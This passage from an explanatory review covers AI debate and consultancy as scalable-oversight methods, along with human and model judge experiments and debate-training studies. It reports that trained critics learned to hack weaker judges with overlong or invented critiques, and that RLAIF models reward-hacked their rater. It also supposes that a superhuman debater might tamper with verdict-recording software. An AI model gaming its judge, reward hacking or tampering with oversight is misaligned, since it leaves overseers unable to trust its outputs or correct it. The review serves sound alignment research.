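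Debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping more of their right answers. The published figures imply that judges corrected about 45% of their initial mistakes in both formats, but abandoned 31% of their right answers after consultancy and 15% after debate. When a consultant argued against a judge's right answer, the judge gave it up about half the time. Judges who were initially wrong and at least 70% confident corrected their answers 33% of the time after debate and 42% after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance. The study therefore gives no sign that debate is better than consultancy at changing firmly held false beliefs.

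Sceptics were also almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start, so a person's general outlook did little to predict whether they would misjudge these particular claims. The experiment therefore compares people with different outlooks more than it compares people who are right with people who are wrong.

Judges were overconfident in both formats, but less so after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so judges who had heard a consultant would have scored better by always reporting 50%.

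### Judges who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues recruited people with false beliefs more deliberately. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that someone has or has not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, each fitting one of the general ones. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, or funded research into them and concluded they were not viable.

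The researchers aimed for a roughly even split between people with true and false general beliefs. Each person read one debate or questioned one consultant, then chose between the specific statements again. The whole study covers 507 human judgments. These are the results for individual judges:

| Format | General belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 61.7% | 70.2% |
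| Debate | False | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | True | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | False | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Nineteen judges went from wrong to right, and four went from right to wrong. Judges who started with a false general belief improved most, though they were still wrong more often than right. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

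The debate group happened to start 10 points below the consultancy group, which makes the contrast look larger. Participants in the panel experiments also read debates and gave a verdict before joining a panel. Adding them to the debate group gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The typical gain is therefore probably closer to 10 points than to 16. With the larger sample, it is also clear that judges did better than chance after a debate. The debate group alone had only 92 judges, too few for their 57.6% accuracy to establish this.

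Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic, to test whether corrections carry over. After the debate about supersonic flight in the 1970s, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

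The judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group.

### Panels of judges

One way to deal with unreliable judges is to take a majority vote among several. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 65% for p = 0.6 but only 35% for p = 0.4, so voting improves accuracy when each judge is usually right and reduces it when each is usually wrong.

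Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were significant, but voting added only a few points to the 59% accuracy of individual judges after a debate.

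Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy. In groups of two to four people who talked for up to ten minutes, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. When one person discussed the question with two language models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also built panels of language models, instructing each one to hold either the true or the false general belief. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even when most copies on a panel had the true belief, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Copies in the minority tended to adopt the majority's position. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

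Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of one model. In the panels of copies, outnumbered judges who held the true belief gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held the false belief switched to the true one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so the voting formula overstates how much they can correct one another. However, the judges in the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

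### Models in place of people

Most of the experiments with language models use a model as the judge, because human judges are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues' results show how differently the two can respond to the same debates. These are the five commercial models, without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
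| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker models, which do not. But all five models were far more accurate than people before and after the debate. The relevant facts were probably in their training data. Someone who only wanted these 100 questions answered would do better to ask a model. For scalable oversight, the improvement from debate matters more, because the judge will not already know the answers.

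Instructing the models to hold false beliefs gave them more room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%. People with false beliefs had improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models were instructed both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments.

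A model judge can also match people's accuracy without making the same mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates, almost the same as people (70.1%). Giving it a persona with the background and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant raised its accuracy to 78.5% when the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% when they did not. But the model agreed with the participants' verdicts slightly less often with a persona (66.1%) than without one (67.9%). Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so these tests do not show how people would respond.

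Weaker model judges may have more to gain from a debate but can also be easier to mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge benefited more from an extra rebuttal, but the critic could easily sway it. Debate may also add little to what a model judge can do alone. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found little to no benefit from debate when looking for sabotaged AI safety research.

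Results with one kind of judge are therefore weak evidence about another. If a model will be the judge, developers can plant errors, as the two OpenAI teams did, and measure how many it catches and how often it rejects sound work. If the model is meant to stand in for people, developers also need human verdicts on some of the same debates, because a model can match people's average accuracy without being misled by the same arguments.

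## Debate as a training signal

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed using the judge's verdicts as rewards to train the debaters. This makes the judge's mistakes matter much more than they would if people used debate only to settle individual questions, where each mistake spoils one answer. A debater trained on the verdicts can learn which mistakes the judge tends to make and how to provoke them.

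Most experiments with language models have used inference-time debate, in which the debaters were not trained on debate outcomes. These experiments test whether a judge can use arguments from models trained for other purposes, mainly to be helpful and honest. They do not test the other half of the proposal, that rewarding the winner will make models more honest. The theory is about debaters whose training has converged, so that neither can find a better way to argue or lie.

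Best-of-16 sampling also favours persuasive speeches, but it can only choose among speeches the model already tends to write. If a model uses a misleading trick in one speech out of a thousand, only about 1.6% of batches of 16 drafts will include it. Training can make the trick much more common. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula for RLHF, a trick that raises βr (the reward times the strength of the optimisation) by 7 becomes about 1,100 (e⁷) times as likely relative to the alternatives, so the model would use it in about half its speeches.

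### How the loop works

Debate training repeats these steps:

1. The developers pick a question. They do not need to know the answer.
2. The model gives two answers, or one copy gives an answer and another copy disputes it. In many experiments, the researchers supply both answers instead.
3. The two copies argue, each with its own instructions.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, often as a probability.
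5. The verdict becomes the reward. If the judge gives Alice's answer a probability of 75%, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
6. An algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write speeches like those that earned high rewards. One model usually plays both debaters, so each adjustment affects both.

Developers can drop the debate after training, so the final test is whether the model's own answers are right. Judge accuracy measures this only indirectly. When researchers assign both debaters their answers, training cannot improve those answers, so the experiment can only show whether debaters trained to win help or mislead the judge.

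### Self-play on hidden stories

Radhakrishnan's one-speech debates at Anthropic had not clearly shown that training debaters to be more persuasive made the judge more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael of NYU found that it did, again using QuALITY questions about a story hidden from the judge. They used a version of Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B that could read a whole story. They first trained it to imitate speeches by the human debaters in the 2023 NYU study and by Khan and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters. It then debated copies of itself in two-round debates, with both sides writing simultaneously.

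GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Before any special training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. To make it less gullible and better calibrated, the researchers trained it on human verdicts from the same two earlier studies, but never on debates by their own models.

To find out which speeches persuaded the judge, the researchers had one side write two versions of its opening speech, then two versions of its second speech after each opening. This gave four possible endings for the judge to score. The reward for an opening was the judge's average confidence in that side over the two endings that followed it. Each debate produced three comparisons, one between the two openings and one between the two second speeches after each opening. With 1,252 questions and a debate for each side, this came to 7,512 comparisons. The researchers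 collected a second batch of the same size after the first round of training.

They trained the model with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Standard DPO uses only the information about which text won. The NYU variant also uses the size of the win, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer one speech:

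P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two speeches. If they are 0.70 and 0.50, the target is about 80%. If they are 0.55 and 0.50, the target is about 59%, so the model learns little from a narrow win that may be due to chance.

The researchers tested the models on 433 other questions. The model that had only imitated earlier debaters won 31% of its debates against an average opponent from the tournament, while the fully trained one won 67%. The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when two copies of the fully trained model debated than when two copies of the imitating model did (p < 0.000001), even though training had not rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate.

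Consultants trained in the same way also persuaded the judge more often. It accepted their answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not measurably change. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive consultants had made the judge less accurate, but that judge was much more willing to believe a lone expert. The NYU judge was at first too suspicious of the new consultants, so some of their extra persuasiveness may only have corrected that suspicion.

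### What the opponent contributed

The researchers compared debate with ordinary consultancy and with two versions that let both answers have a consultant. These are the judge's accuracies, averaged over models from different stages of training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One consultant | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose scores the researchers average | 72% |
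| Double consultancy | Both consultants together, though neither has seen the other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters, who can respond to each other | 77% |

Debate beats consultancy by 9 points. Showing the judge the cases for both answers side by side, as double consultancy does, yields 7 of those points. The other 2 could come from the debaters' rebuttals or from their training, since the models in double consultancy had trained only as lone consultants.

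Debates with one speech per side help separate these explanations. Neither debater has seen the other's speech, so the judge reads two independent speeches, as in double consultancy with one speech each. If the judge is more accurate with debate-trained models in this format, the difference must come from what the models learned in training, not from rebuttal. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge was just as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates. They conclude that rebuttal did little, and suggest that training against an opponent may explain the rest of debate's advantage.

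The models' speeches support this explanation. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants used 70% fewer quotes, although that change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted text in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. A confident assertion without evidence presumably looks weaker beside a speech that quotes the story. A consultant's speech is never compared with another speech during training, so the consultant has less reason to find evidence.

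The researchers also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the speeches. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to persuade the original judge in particular.

The debaters did write speeches that looked like rebuttals. In one debate about why a family was travelling to other planets, each debater quoted a different relative and accused the other of misreading the quote. An 8-billion-parameter model may be too weak to rebut an argument well enough to change a verdict. Quoting also works well on these questions, because the story usually contains more support for the right answer. The 4-point gain is good evidence that training to win can make debaters more useful when they have a text to quote from, but much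 weaker evidence about problems in which the judge has to follow an argument.

Gould and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result with a substitute for training that needs less compute, in which a model writes several drafts and keeps the best. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they found that a critic's contributions made the judge more accurate, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

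### Better answers and a worse judge

Mathematics problems make a better test of the full proposal, because the model can propose its own answer and researchers can check whether its answers improve. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open Chinese model, by reinforcement learning on such problems. One copy solved a problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged. The model's solutions became more accurate, but the later DeepMind study reports that the critic also learned to win with spurious critiques, which made the judge less reliable as training went on.

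These findings are compatible because, as in open debate, training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, not on the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems, and the judge accepts 90% of the right solutions and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then correct 84% of the time. If a critic that is good at inventing errors lowers the acceptance rates to 50% and 10%, the judge is correct only 58% of the time. But a right solution still earns 0.4 more reward on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.5 before, so training continues to push the model towards right answers. This stops only if the critic gets the judge to reject right and wrong solutions equally often.

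Other details make the gain in accuracy harder to interpret. Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems, which came from the well-known MATH dataset, and the judge could already assess them well. To leave room for improvement, the researchers limited the model's private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, so part of the gain may come from learning to reason within that limit. Carro and colleagues list the experiment as evidence that debate training can raise accuracy, but they consider judge hacking an open problem.

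### Debate against ordinary AI feedback

A Google DeepMind team including Kenton and Janzer (2026) asked whether debate could make training on AI feedback more robust. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model takes the place of the human raters in RLHF. The model in training can learn to exploit the rater's errors, a form of reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing better at the intended task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team used difficult mathematics problems, similar to those in a US competition for strong high-school students. Each debate went as follows:

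1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. Bob, the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique. Depending on the run, the limit is 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads both and decides eight times, independently, whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts that favour her, and Bob gets the rest. Either can lose reward for breaking the format rules, and Bob also loses some for writing too much.
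5. The training algorithm adjusts the model, using its speeches in both roles.

The model in training belonged to the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers froze, so it could not learn to resist the debaters' tricks. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

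The ordinary RLAIF baseline used the same judge but left out Bob. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on rewards from an answer key, which shows roughly how much the model could have improved with perfect verdicts. These are the highest accuracies that each kind of training reached on problems outside the training set:

| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% |
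| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and perfect verdicts, but its lead was only about 2 points. The DeepMind researchers consider debate's stability later in training more important. Baseline accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps. Without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they cannot know when to stop training.

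To measure how well the judge held up, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and around 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. An invented example shows why it is useful here:

| 100 solutions | Right solutions | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 70 | 63 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
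| After reward hacking | 68 | 65 | 26 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

The coefficient shows that the verdicts have become much less informative, even though the reward alone would suggest that the model had improved. In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Some of that stability may have come from slower training. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, to keep the game from becoming unstable, and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. A model that changes more slowly may take longer to discover a judge's weaknesses, with or without a critic. The best debate-trained model also solved only about 8 percentage points more problems than the judge, a much smaller gap in ability than a person would face when supervising a superhuman system.

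### The critic can hack the judge too

The result also depended on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, Bob learned to write much longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

A critic would learn this because of how it is rewarded. At her best, Alice was right about three quarters of the time, and whenever she was right, Bob gained only if he persuaded the judge that she was wrong. He therefore gained little by being accurate. The team tried telling Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, and also tried telling him to make the strongest case against every solution. But they rewarded him the same way under both instructions, and his reward rose whenever the judge rejected Alice's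 answer.

Limits of up to 150 words kept Bob from dominating, but the researchers acknowledge that a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining an error clearly to the judge. A counterexample to a faulty program may fit in two sentences, while explaining a subtle mistake in a long proof may take a page.

Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the problem. Carro and colleagues tried panels of language models, but the debaters had not trained against them, so the results cannot show whether a jury is harder to hack.

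The DeepMind team's other experiments were more encouraging about debate's robustness:

- With a deliberately weaker judge, the model hacked the judge faster. An extra round in which Alice replied to Bob compensated for this.
- When instructions told the model to behave in a misaligned way, training still increased its accuracy, and more so with debate than without. With the weaker judge, the baseline quickly started hacking and debate did not.

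The second experiment shows that the rewards can overcome a bad instruction. An aim that a model has developed itself and conceals is presumably harder to train away, so the result is reassuring mainly about models that have no hidden aim.

The researchers also used correct answers to train a critic to convince the judge. The critic improved, but slowly. They suggest this was because the judge was too inconsistent and too stubborn, like the judges in Elasky and colleagues' study who dismissed accurate objections. If a critic finds a real error and the judge ignores it, the critic learns from the reward to try something else.

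The DeepMind team and Wells and colleagues used similar games, but judge hacking decreased relative to the baseline in one experiment and worsened in the other. The DeepMind researchers emphasise that their models were more capable and their problems harder, so the models had room to improve at both solving and criticising. If this explains the different results, debate training needs models that still make real errors and models able to find them. But the experiments also differed in their training methods and limits on reasoning, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

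### Weak liars

Early judges may have succeeded more because the liars they faced were unskilled than because debate helped them. Human consultants at NYU had fooled judges far more often than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 had not been rewarded for lying well.

Models have since become much more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably, even when the experts had researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Much of the advantage came from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that was limited to human speed and length.

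This was persuasion in conversation, with no opposing AI system to object, so it resembles consultancy more than debate. But it suggests that studies with the models of 2023 and 2024 underestimated how persuasive a dishonest debater could be. It is also another reason to limit the length of speeches, since a debater who can flood the judge with information may win before anyone has checked it.

So far, models have mostly learned crude tricks from training, such as the "at first glance" formula of Radhakrishnan's debater and the invented faults of Wells and colleagues' critic. These tricks may have been enough because the judges were weak. If developers train judges to resist them, training will reward debaters for finding subtler ones. No experiment has yet shown how long this cycle would continue or whether debaters or judges would prevail.

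The case for optimism is that training also improves the honest side. A critic made from the same model as the one in training improves along with it, while a fixed rater falls further behind. The DeepMind researchers therefore think debate has a better chance of scaling than methods that only update the rater or restrict how far the model can change. In the NYU experiment, the judge became more accurate as both sides trained to win, including when they defended wrong answers. But the judge does not automatically improve along with the model, and the critic can help only with errors it can explain to the judge.

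### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Irving discussed these prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records their 90-minute exchange at ILIAD III, a conference on AI alignment. Each stated beliefs that the other might reject, and the listener held his hand higher the more strongly he disagreed.

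Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of aligning AI systems far more capable than people. He expected it to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

Yudkowsky's claim also covers the institutions that would use debate. A method could work in principle and still fail if they choose a judge with an unnoticed weakness, stop testing too early or rely on evidence from models that are too weak. On that view, success with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model offers little reassurance, because nobody can run the same test on a superintelligent system before one exists. A debater that far ahead of its judge might also win by means other than argument, such as tampering with the software that records the verdict. The experiments gave debaters no opportunity to do this.

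Irving thinks the problem is within reach but does not claim that debate already solves it. By June 2026 he was chief scientist of Resolution, a new nonprofit working on the alignment of superintelligence. That month he told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale. Researchers cannot yet prove that one would work even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system. Obfuscated arguments remain a central obstacle, and Irving knows of no good solution to them.

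He also expects a "phase shift" as models pass human ability. Developers currently train models on tasks that people can still mostly check, and good behaviour on those tasks may not carry over to tasks people can't check. Irving gave an example from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Similarly, a debater that has learned to be honest about mathematics might not be honest about other subjects.

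Reed suggested that more capable models should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but thought developers were relying on this too heavily. He and Dario Amodei, his co-author on the original debate paper and now the head of Anthropic, have disagreed about this since 2018 or 2019. By Irving's account, Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving said that a perfectly aligned superintelligence could supervise the training of all weaker models, but developers don't have one, so they have to use weaker models to help supervise stronger ones.

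Current models also cannot debate for long. People can argue for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points, but Irving said that models become less accurate after a couple of turns and the exchange breaks down. Most experiments have therefore used one to three rounds. These short debates cannot show whether a longer one would give an honest debater time to expose a complicated lie or give a liar time to hide it with more arguments.

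Irving therefore wants researchers to recreate, at small scale, an obstacle they expect to face with superintelligent systems, so they can compare training methods that overcome it with methods that fail. None of the training experiments on stories or mathematics was designed to do this for obfuscated arguments.
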